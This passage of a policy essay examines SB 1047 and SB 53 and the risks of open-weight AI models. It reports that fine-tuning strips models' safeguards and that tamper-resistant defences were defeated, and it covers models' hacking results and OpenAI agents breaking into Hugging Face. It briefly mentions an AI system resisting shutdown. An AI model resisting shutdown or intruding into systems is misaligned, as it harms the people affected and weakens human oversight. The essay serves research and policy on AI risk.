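The method had limits, some of which the authors stated. It gave no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and it could not account for dangers nobody had thought of. It also dealt only with deliberate misuse. In a footnote, the authors set aside scenarios in which an AI system itself takes over, calling them speculative. But Lessig worried especially about a system that resists being disabled, so a finding of low marginal risk from hackers would not have reassured him.

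On 30 July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the Assembly, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) issued a report on open weights. *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, called the report's approach a "marginal risk analysis". NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, or accepting or promoting them. It recommended that the government not restrict them "at this time", but monitor them and be ready to respond.

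NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to do this for many of the risks, and it wanted to keep the option of restricting models later. It also acknowledged that its report offered "relatively little insight" into future releases. The recommendation therefore supported Ball's view that nobody had yet shown enough danger to justify restrictions, but it provided little information about the models SB 1047 was written for, which did not exist yet.

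### How far open models trail closed ones

If companies keep publishing models that match the closed models of a few months earlier, any dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will soon appear in one that can be downloaded. The length of the delay matters because defenders can use that time to prepare.

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the leading model, using an index that combines scores from many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model at the time was not clearly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. The average delay was four months, or six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the leading one.

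Epoch thought its estimate might be too low for two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Companies with closed models also hold back some of their strongest ones, so those aren't in the index.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking. It compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks, the easiest needing some technical background and the hardest ten or more years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

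The institute also ran the models through simulated attacks on computer networks. It described one in detail, "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier. UK AISI trusted this comparison less than the one on short tasks because it rested on only a few simulated networks. In its earlier tests, open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

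The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar results in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* added an estimate for hacking alone, using GLM-5.3, a newer Z.ai model.

| Measurement | Open model | Closed model or group it matched | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May 2026 | Best available each day | Leading models | 4 months on average, 6 on the stricter test |
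| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Leading closed models | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates use different tests, so comparing them does not show whether the delay shrank or grew during 2026, but all of them are under a year. UK AISI also warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which in April had produced some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen.

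SB 1047 would not have covered Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, although it was about as capable as o3, one of OpenAI's leading models of the previous year. Epoch estimated that Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, less than 6 percent of the bill's threshold. At the lower price Clark had estimated in 2024, that training would have cost about $4 million. Kimi K2.5 used little more than a quarter of the operations Epoch estimated for GPT-4, yet it scored far higher on Epoch's index. Epoch gave no training figures for the stronger open models that followed in April.

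### Tests for hacking and biological misuse

The institutes also tested what the models could do, because a delay of a few months does not establish that any open model is dangerous. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together between those dates. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports mixed results.

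Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if instructed to and given initial access. On a harder test involving 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

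The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker. Completing the simulated attack falls far short of shutting down a power grid or causing the $500 million of damage that SB 1047 treated as a critical harm. But the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying. Similarly, CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack on a known flaw.

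Moonshot later released the weights, according to the trade publication TechInformed. NTIA had wanted the government to be able to monitor open models, and by 2026 the institutes could test one within a week, but they had no power to stop its release.

Price also affects how many people can use a model for an attack. UK AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two Chinese open models it tested. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but $85 would pay for about 70 attempts with it.

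The best evidence of a practical danger came from Epoch in October. Its researchers used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned these fixes into working attacks that needed a single click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. In 2024 Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had cited open-source software's long record of reducing risk. Publishing a fix early lets other people check it, but this helps less if attackers can use the fix before users get the update.

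Open models helped defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system able to stop one attack could stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, called this overstated, saying that a hospital cannot adapt within a week as a ransomware gang can.

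Kapoor and colleagues had partly anticipated this disagreement. Their low estimate for automated flaw-finding assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. Defenders still had better access in 2026, because closed models remained ahead and their owners could let defenders use them early. The assumption about investment was less safe, since the victims of an attack are often organisations with small security budgets. UK AISI said that defenders had only "a short window to prepare".

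Evidence on biological weapons is much thinner. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that by December 2025 the best models could outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting lab work. It also estimated that open models were four to eight months behind. If that gap held for biology, open models would have reached a similar level during 2026, but a general estimate is weak evidence about one subject.

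CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 did not fill this gap, because it did not check whether the model's answers were right. It found that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. A better test would measure how much further people get with the model than similar people get without it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists such trials, automated tests, and expert attempts to draw out dangerous help as the three main ways of testing for misuse. It describes the whole field as methodologically immature and often opaque.

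### Safeguards added after the main training

Fine-tuning can remove an open-weight model's refusals. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that with enough fine-tuning on enough data, "safeguards for any model can be undone", and that developers can at most hope to make undoing them too burdensome. People who had disagreed about SB 1047 wrote the paper together. Casper and Bengio had signed the academics' letter supporting the bill, and Hendrycks had headed its main sponsor. Their co-authors included Bommasani, who helped write the paper on marginal risk, and a researcher at Hugging Face.

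The practical question is therefore how hard it is to undo a safeguard. In August 2024, as the legislature was finishing SB 1047, Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a promising method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Ordinary safety training only teaches a model to refuse. Their method also aimed to make the model resist later attempts to remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. They applied it to refusals and, separately, to restricting knowledge useful for weapons.

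The researchers reported that their method was the first to withstand their own demanding tests, and they hoped such work would help open models comply with regulation. The Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation sponsored SB 1047, provided much of the computing power. If the method had lasted, a company could have published a covered model and still had a good case that its safeguards were reasonable.

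*A Few Steps Further* (2026) recounts that the defence's claimed robustness disappeared when Qi and colleagues repeated the tests under slightly different conditions. The defence's developers had tested it against attacks they chose, but a real attacker can choose a different attack and keep trying.

Each group of researchers tested its own defence in its own way. To address this, *TamperBench* (2026) put 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences, through the same nine kinds of tampering. The paper described a "crisis" of reproducible and realistic evaluation in the field. Until someone else has tried to defeat a defence, a published claim that it resists tampering is therefore weak evidence that a developer took reasonable care.

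### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Another approach is to remove material on subjects such as dangerous pathogens from the training data so that the model doesn't learn about them. Someone fine-tuning the model would then have to teach it the missing subject, which should take more work than removing its refusals.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, is the main study of this idea. The team included researchers at UK AISI and at EleutherAI, which had criticised SB 1047. Filtering the training text in several stages significantly reduced the model's knowledge of subjects related to biological weapons, and took less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train the model. Casper and colleagues, who reported these results, noted that the filter also removed many harmless documents.

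Filtering pretraining data has lasted better than any safeguard added later. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering takes "orders of magnitude" more computing power to undo, but still calls robust protection for open-weight models an unsolved problem.

Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that filtering training data works only in some cases. Casper and colleagues concluded that removing a whole field of science can build a durable safeguard, but that removing a narrow topic, or examples of bad behaviour such as toxic language, does not. OpenAI tried one form of filtering on its open-weight gpt-oss models and found it ineffective, so how the filtering is done may matter a great deal. Nobody yet knows how well filtering would work for hacking, because much the same knowledge helps attackers and defenders.

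Removing a whole field, such as virology, from the training data makes a model safer to publish but less useful to doctors and vaccine researchers, who are among the people open weights are supposed to help. Filtering also cannot stop someone from collecting the missing documents and giving them to the model to read.

The same problem is more acute for specialised biology models, which learn from protein or gene sequences instead of ordinary text and whose developers typically publish the weights. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested filtering in such models, including against malicious fine-tuning, and stressed the limits of current practice. A separate protein study, which trained models with between 35 million and 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins, had more encouraging results. The models did worse on tasks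 involving viruses but no worse on other proteins, and the effect was stronger in the larger models. Models this small would have fallen far below SB 1047's thresholds.

In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi tried to improve on filtering. They filtered medical text, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, out of the training data and also repeatedly pushed the model during training to become worse at predicting such text. They then measured how much medical text it took to fine-tune the model to predict new medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. For a model with 1 billion parameters, it took more than 20 times as much text as with filtering alone.

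If an attacker hypothetically needed $5,000 to undo a filter, the new method would raise the cost 20-fold to $100,000, which would deter a lone amateur but not a well-funded group. The result may not carry over to the largest models, because Glarou and Jaggi used a very small one and predicting medical papers is not the same as being able to treat patients or make a weapon.

### Testing for the worst case before release

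Since nobody can guarantee that safeguards will last, a developer can estimate how dangerous a model would be without them. OpenAI did this in 2025 before publishing its gpt-oss models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, took the attacker's role by fine-tuning a private copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models.

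The altered copy did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below "High", its threshold for serious danger in these areas. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal group of safety advisers reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did not reach the High level, even after fine-tuning with what the company called its "field-leading" methods. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

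This is close to the testing that SB 1047 would have required, and OpenAI showed that a company could do it and publish the result. It would have mattered in court that OpenAI judged its own model against its own threshold and relied partly on the fact that other open models already scored about as well on most of the biological tests.

That second argument can fail when many companies use it in turn. Suppose ten developers each publish a model that makes some attack 10 percent more likely than it was before. Each can say that it added little, but after the tenth release the attack is about 2.6 times as likely as it was before the first. SB 1047 would have only partly prevented this. Its exclusion for public information did not count information available only from other covered models, but its test of whether a model had materially enabled a harm probably did take those models into account.

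Other developers have since published their own tests. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers an open-weight coding model from Meta. The testers concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to increase the risk of unskilled people making moderately harmful chemical or biological weapons, or of skilled people making very harmful biological ones.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the American company's first open-weight model, which has about 501 billion parameters. Reflection tested whether Beam would help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or hacking, and looked for signs that it might escape human control. It also brought in outside companies, including Gray Swan and Irregular, before release. Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. These rates are for the model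 as released, so they are weak evidence of how a fine-tuned copy would behave.

All these reports cover models that their developers later released. A company whose tests revealed a serious danger would probably keep the weights private and might never publish the tests. The reports give good examples of how to test, but they cannot show how often testing stops a dangerous release.

### What reasonable care could look like now

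In 2024, Brooks complained that a company would learn what "reasonable" meant only at trial. The experiments since then have made the word less vague, because a court could compare a developer's conduct with what others have already done.

A careful developer could now filter the most dangerous subjects out of the training text, then fine-tune the finished model to find out what an attacker could get from it. It could let outside testers try the same, and it could decide in advance what result would make it keep the weights private. Casper and colleagues also suggest staged release, in which the developer first offers limited access, watches for unexpected uses and publishes the weights only later. This would give the developer part of the benefit of waiting, while it can still withdraw the model, and give defenders more time.

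In August 2025, OpenAI described how it had tested a model without relying on its refusals. After that, a company that tested its own model only with the refusals in place would find that choice even harder to defend. The standard would not be the same for everyone, though, because OpenAI used its own advanced training methods for the test, and a research coalition with free use of a supercomputer but few staff could not easily copy it.

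Even careful testing would leave two problems. There is no agreed standard for how strong a test result must be to make a model too dangerous to publish. Tests also show only the capabilities that testers could bring out at the time. If someone later finds a better way to use the model, the developer can update its safety protocol but cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.

### Whether the expectations of 2024 held

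Supporters of SB 1047 expected models to become dangerous within a few years, and the evidence on hacking has moved toward their view. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to find software flaws automatically. By late 2026, an open model could turn Firefox fixes into attacks for about $1,000. But the institutes' tests and Epoch's experiment took place under controlled conditions and do not show an open model causing harm on the scale the bill was written to prevent. The supporters' fear about biological weapons remains plausible but untested.

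Supporters were also right to doubt that safeguards would survive release. Lessig had said he might worry less if developers could build safeguards into open weights that others could not remove. Filtering has come closest, but it only makes removal harder.

The critics were right that the models of 2024 added little to most of the dangers people feared, and NTIA's decision not to restrict them still looks right for those models. They were also right that open models would help defenders and researchers. UK AISI, which has warned about the risks, uses open weights for some of its safety research. The critics' assumption that a model's dangers could be handled when they appeared was weaker. Governments can now detect a dangerous ability quickly, but Moonshot was still free to publish Kimi K3's weights days after the tests.

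In 2024 the two sides argued mostly about Meta, and critics warned that SB 1047 would drive it to close its models. The bill never became law, yet Epoch lists Muse Spark, Meta's leading model in spring 2026, as available only through an online service. Neither side foresaw that the open models closest to the frontier would come from Chinese companies, over which California had little practical power. A law that made an American developer withhold its weights would have reduced the danger only if no comparable Chinese model was available, and by mid-2026 several were available.

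## Whether the amendments changed minds, and the veto

In June 2024, before most of this evidence existed, Mowshowitz ended his post on the amended bill by asking who would change their mind because of the amendments. He wrote that critics could still have good reasons to oppose the bill, but that those reasons had to be "based on what the bill now actually says". He also wanted critics to admit that the bill was better written and covered less, and to tone down their claims.

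The amendments gave critics a reason to change their minds only where they met the critics' objections. The table shows what each person or organisation had wanted, what lawmakers changed, and where each stood afterwards. It includes Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Li appear to have said nothing in public about the final text, so it is unclear whether they changed their minds.

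| Who | What they had wanted or objected to | What lawmakers changed | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | Clearer safety standard, lighter testing duties, rules for updating thresholds, broader definition of open source | Adopted "reasonable care"; required specific tests before release instead of before training | Opposed, but credited "positive changes" |
| EleutherAI, Hugging Face | Same, in a joint letter with Mozilla | Same | No known statement |
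| AI Alliance | Workable exemption, duties only where developers have control, exceptions for open source | Abolished the exemption; limited some duties, including shutdown, to models under the developer's control | Opposed; its concerns "remain" |
| Buterin | Thought early versions could restrict open models | June and August amendments | Broadly favourable, with a doubt about "reasonable care" |
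| Li | Shutdown duty | Limited it to models the developer controls | No known statement |
| Lofgren | Shutdown duty, thin evidence, liability for other people's misuse | Same, and adopted "reasonable care" | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Penalties after a catastrophe instead of enforcement before harm | Limited fines to cases of harm or imminent threat | Thought the benefits likely outweighed the costs |
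| Ball | Liability for open models, vague standards, a new state agency | Adopted "reasonable care"; moved the agency's main functions elsewhere | Opposed |
| Howard | Burden on open-source developers | June amendments | Still critical in mid-June; no known statement on the final text |
| Mowshowitz | Publishers' responsibility for heavily modified models | Limited it in June | Supportive throughout |

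### Two who warmed to the bill

Anthropic changed its position most clearly. On 23 July, it wrote to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks that it might support the bill if lawmakers amended it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), it wanted the law to focus on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused, with less enforcement beforehand. The August amendments partly met this request. They restricted fines but still let the Attorney General ask a court to stop a dangerous release. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, as Brice (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI’s potentially catastrophic danger*. He did not endorse the bill, and he remained wary of overly broad enforcement. His assessment is little evidence of how researchers viewed the bill's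 effect on open weights, because Anthropic keeps its own models' weights private.

Buterin more closely resembles the people this dispute divided. The Shib Daily's *Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin Champion California’s AI Safety Bill* (2024) reported that he thought earlier versions could have restricted open models and that the final one seemed more balanced. He still questioned whether anyone would interpret the duty of reasonable care in a way that restricted open weights. If the report is right, he changed his view because the text had changed, as Mowshowitz had hoped critics would. But the site, which belongs to another cryptocurrency project, paraphrased rather than quoted him, and it gave no example of his criticising the earlier versions while they were current.

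### The objections lawmakers met

Lawmakers did resolve the complaint about shutting down downloaded copies, but some critics had already dropped it. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face made no request about shutdown in their letter of 8 August, although Li and Lofgren had both attacked the kill switch that week.

Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, told Lofgren on 11 August that the bill clearly required a developer to be able to shut down a model only while the developer possessed it. The July wording was less clear than he claimed, but the August text made this clear. On 15 August, the day Wiener announced the amendments, Lofgren and seven other members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill. Scott Alexander, in his Astral Codex Ten account of the campaign, quoted a complaint that their letter prominently cited Li's essay.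 Li's objection to the kill switch may therefore have reached the governor just as lawmakers were removing the basis for it.

After the amendments, Lofgren said her core concerns remained. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, an opponent's commentary published by From the New World, quotes her as complaining of "little evidentiary basis" and of harm to open-source development from liability for downstream use. Both complaints were in her original letter and the amendments resolved neither, so her continued opposition was consistent.

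The AI Alliance does worse on Mowshowitz's test. While Newsom was deciding, it issued a short statement saying that the concerns it had raised in May remained, without mentioning any of the amendments. One of those concerns was the duty to shut down downloaded copies, which was no longer in the bill. The Alliance still had good grounds for opposing the bill. It had asked lawmakers to make the limited duty exemption workable, but they abolished it. It had also asked them to limit developers' obligations to models they controlled, but they did not do this for the duties owed before release. The statement referred only to "undue burdens" on open-source development in general.

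Mowshowitz had also regretted the loss of the exemption, because it protected developers of weaker models, and he thought opponents had misrepresented it.

The $10 million floor addressed another complaint, that the state might regulate startups as developers for fine-tuning models. After the bill passed, Mozilla still objected that state officials would control the computing thresholds with no legal requirement to update them as AI proved safe. It feared this would harm startups, small businesses and researchers.

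The cost floors left officials little room to cover more developers by lowering the compute thresholds. At Clark's rough price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $10 million buys about 1.4 × 10^25. Lowering the fine-tuning threshold from 3 × 10^25 could therefore have covered only people who spent between $10 million and $21 million modifying one model. Lowering the threshold for original models would have covered nobody new, because any model that cost more than $100 million would already have used over 10^26 operations. Mozilla's fear makes more sense if the harm came indirectly, from large companies no longer publishing models for small firms to build on.

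### The objection that remained

Whether large companies kept publishing weights depended on how responsible the original developer was for copies that other people modified. Lawmakers had reduced this responsibility in August but not removed it. Calvin's overview of the amendments lists three changes under open source: the $10 million floor, the rule that nobody becomes a developer because of other people's earlier fine-tuning, and the transfer of CalCompute to the University of California. These changes helped people who fine-tune models or do academic research, but they did not reduce what a company that published weights had to do.

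Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments were "more about optics than substance" and did little for academic institutions and open-source communities. He understated what academics gained from the CalCompute change, but he was largely right about publishers of open-weight models.

Elsewhere in the overview, Calvin did reassure publishers that a developer would not be liable if its model had not helped the attacker. He gave the example of a malicious person who could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, but hardly any criminal could do that, because it would cost $100 million.

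Ball had opposed the bill since February but had hoped that Anthropic's letter would lead to a workable compromise. After reading the amended bill, he pointed out that the duty of reasonable care still covered fine-tunes made by other developers. Critical harm could include a cyberattack aided by precise instructions from a model. Depending on how a court defined "precise", he wrote, users could get such instructions from nearly any model by bypassing its safeguards.

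He had understood Anthropic's proposal to mean that the quality of a company's safety plan would largely decide whether the company was liable, although he acknowledged that others read it differently. The final bill made the plan one consideration among several. Ball feared that this would be close to strict liability, especially for developers of open models. He also objected to requiring developers to submit a description each year of how their safety plans might fall short. He thought an open-weight developer would in effect be admitting in writing every year that its models were less secure than closed ones, and that somebody could later use the admission against it.

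The fear of strict liability was exaggerated, because a developer could have defended itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care. Ball's best point was to ask what a developer should do if a step that made its model harder to misuse also made the model worse. Filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data does both, and the bill did not specify how courts should weigh one effect against the other.

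Ball also wrote that part of his reaction might have come from facing "any compromise" on a bill he had always thought fundamentally flawed, and he promised to update his views if new evidence appeared. Together with his concession that the amended bill was a light remedy, this was most of what Mowshowitz had asked of critics, but Ball did not change sides.

Other critics had accepted Wiener's aims and objected only that the text didn't match them, so better drafting should have been most likely to persuade them. Howard wrote in mid-June, in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, that the bill's impact would be very different from what Wiener seemed to have in mind. Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, told the Los Angeles Times in August that Meta was "aligned with the way (Wiener) describes the bill" but worried about its effect on open-source innovation. He also called it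 "a really hard bill to red line and fix". Wiener announced his changes a week later, and Meta declined to discuss them.

### Supporters who thought the bill too weak

Supporters also had complaints about the amendments. Mowshowitz called the June bill "severely weakened" and blamed lobbyists and exaggerated claims for making Wiener feel bullied into the changes. He welcomed the new rule on heavily modified copies and the clearer wording on shutdown, but the $100 million cost test dismayed him because of the models it would exempt.

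He hoped the test would not matter much in practice, because companies would soon spend far more than $100 million on their best models, and a model below that line would trail others that the bill covered. This reasoning works better for closed models than for open ones. A company can monitor how people use its closed model, but anyone can download an open model, strip its safeguards and run it unmonitored. An attacker may therefore find a weaker open model more useful than a stronger closed one.

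By August Mowshowitz was less unhappy. In his *Guide to SB 1047*, he saw many of the latest changes as strict improvements, but thought a few big compromises, made to meet Anthropic's requests, weakened the bill's protections somewhat. He still supported the bill. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reported that other experts were upset because lawmakers had made changes at the direction of technology companies.

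The Shib Daily attributed a similar worry to Hendrycks, that the cost thresholds could create a "safe harbor" for smaller but dangerous projects. This would be a striking criticism from the head of the bill's main sponsor, which had presented the fine-tuning threshold as a protection for open source. Without his original words, it is hard to know whether he meant it as an objection to the bill.

### What Newsom wrote

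Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September for reasons that had little to do with these arguments. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected first that the bill selected models by their cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous, and that a law covering only the largest could give people "a false sense of security".

He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model, such as whether it worked in a high-risk setting, helped to make critical decisions or handled sensitive data. In his view, the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. Finally, he objected that the bill was not based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, which he thought regulation required.

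Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters about the need to act. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. He also disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

In his veto message, Newsom did not mention open source, model weights, fine-tuning, modified copies, the shutdown duty or developers' liability. He came closest when he warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", which might include open models or just mean the industry in general. He also called for severe consequences for "bad actors", but did not say whether he meant people who misuse a model or companies that release one carelessly.

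He had been more direct twelve days earlier, at a conference on 17 September, when he said he worried about the bill's "chilling effect", particularly on the open-source community. So he was probably thinking about open weights when he vetoed the bill, but he chose not to give them as a reason.

If he meant the reasons he did give, they have opposite implications for open weights. Regulating smaller models would have covered many more developers that publish weights, including some that could never have spent $100 million. Regulating by use would have shifted duties from publishers toward whoever deployed the model, much as Howard had proposed.

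Newsom did not address malicious users, who would ignore rules about use. Alexander asked whether al-Qaeda would comply with California regulations after fine-tuning one of Meta's models for terrorism.

### Whether he meant it

Many of the bill's supporters thought Newsom's objection that it exempted small models was not his real reason for the veto. Alexander doubted that anyone believed the bill should fail because it left small models alone. Mowshowitz noted that Newsom had worried about a chilling effect on small players and then faulted the bill for exempting them. He did not believe Newsom would have been more likely to sign a broader bill, and suspected that industry lobbying or Newsom's presidential ambitions had led to the veto.

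Those who doubted Newsom's motives may be right, but his stated reason deserves more credit than they gave it. Mowshowitz himself had complained about the models that the cost test would miss, and Kimi K2.5, a strong open model, later fell far below the computing threshold too. Someone worried about dangerous open-weight models could have made Newsom's criticism of SB 1047, and would have wanted a bill that covered more of them.

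### What the veto left undecided

Opponents treated the veto as a victory for openness. Ng wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that open source had come closer to "a major blow" than many people realised. The veto removed the threat he saw, at least for a while. But in his veto message, Newsom neither adopted Ng's argument nor rejected the view of Lessig and the other academics that a company should answer for the foreseeable misuse of weights it publishes.

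On the day of the veto, Newsom proposed a group of researchers, led by Li, a prominent defender of open models, to develop guardrails for future legislation (Fortune, 2024). According to Mowshowitz, the other members were Tino Cuéllar, who served on a National Academy of Sciences committee on the ethics of computing research, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley.

Regulation by use could still burden people who work with open models. One example was AB 2013, which Newsom had already signed. From January 2026, it required developers to publish information about a generative AI system's training data before making the system available to Californians. Mowshowitz pointed out that the law made no exception for open models and also covered anyone who substantially modified an existing system. He presumed that this would usually include fine-tuning. A small company that fine-tuned a published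 model might therefore have had to document its data under AB 2013, although SB 1047 would have required nothing of it. Documenting data is much easier than preventing a catastrophe, but AB 2013 had no $10 million floor to protect small developers.

Without SB 1047, a company that published weights still faced ordinary negligence law. Hendrycks thought the fight had at least made developers more aware that they had to take reasonable care or risk liability. In a statement from his office, Senator Wiener instead emphasised that companies building extremely powerful technology faced "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers.

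Ball, who had welcomed neither the bill nor the prospect of regulation by use, suggested that lawmakers break SB 1047 into smaller pieces and consider audits, whistleblower protection and transparency requirements for AI companies separately. He expected that serious effort on any one of them would produce something sensible. His list did not include making original developers responsible for modified copies of their models.

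## What SB 53 kept and what it left out

Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, another of Wiener's bills on catastrophic AI risk. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls SB 1047 a stricter version of the new law. SB 53 consists mainly of transparency rules and whistleblower protection, which is close to what Ball had suggested after the veto. The bill also included audits, the other item on his list, until shortly before it passed. The law contains no shutdown requirement and no ban on dangerous releases.

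### The governor's working group

The law grew out of the work of the group that Newsom had asked Li, Cuéllar and Chayes to lead. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) as a draft in March 2025 and in final form on 17 June. People from both sides of the earlier dispute took part. Bommasani had helped write the 2024 paper on marginal risk. Gonzalez, who had warned that SB 1047 would "kill" open models, was a senior adviser, and Bengio and Lessig, who had campaigned for the bill, reviewed the draft. They had not necessarily come to agree, since reviewers may not endorse a report and this one took no position on any particular bill.

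On the question of evidence, the group came closer to Lessig than to the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047. It argued that good policy can rest on prediction as well as on past harm, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. It also wrote that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto, and even since its own March draft, citing among other things a finding that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. But the group called the evidence on weapons and loss of control inconclusive overall, and noted that some experts thought such dangers were decades away while others expected them within months.

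The group advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, but it compared AI models in general with earlier technologies, such as search engines, whereas Kapoor and colleagues had also compared open models with closed ones. If an open model and a closed one can both help someone make a weapon and a search engine cannot, both models add risk compared with the search engine, though the open one might add very little compared with the closed one. The group's comparison is the right one for deciding whether to regulate AI models at all, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a company should publish weights.

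The group's list of leading models in March 2025 nevertheless included several that anyone could download, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.3. The group treated R1 as evidence that developers needed less computing power than before to reach a given level of ability. It also advised against ordinary thresholds based on company size, because small developers like DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. Business groups later quoted this passage to legislators.

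In discussing transparency, the group treated responsibility along the chain from developer to user largely as a matter of sharing information. Bommasani and colleagues argued that if developers disclose a model's risks and the precautions they took, companies that build on the model can adjust their own precautions. The group also proposed requiring developers to report incidents and letting downstream users do so voluntarily. These measures would help a hospital that wants to fine-tune a published model safely, but they would not stop someone from fine-tuning the model to attack the hospital or determine who should pay for the damage.

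### From the report to the bill

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and in early July he added safety and reporting rules based on the group's findings. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report "perhaps gave the green light" for these additions. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Economic Security California Action and Encode, also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project.

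The July text required a large developer to explain its reasoning if releasing a model "would pose a catastrophic risk", but it did not ban such releases. A developer could therefore have published the weights of a model it considered catastrophically risky, as long as it gave its reasons.

A shutdown provision returned briefly on 16 July, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed, and Wiener accepted, an amendment requiring large developers to disclose in their published safety protocols whether they could promptly shut down copies of their models. The amendment covered only copies "owned and controlled" by the developer. The committee's staff explained that nobody can fully shut down an open-weight model "under any circumstance", and stressed that the amendment would not require developers to be able to shut down their models, only to disclose whether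 they could.

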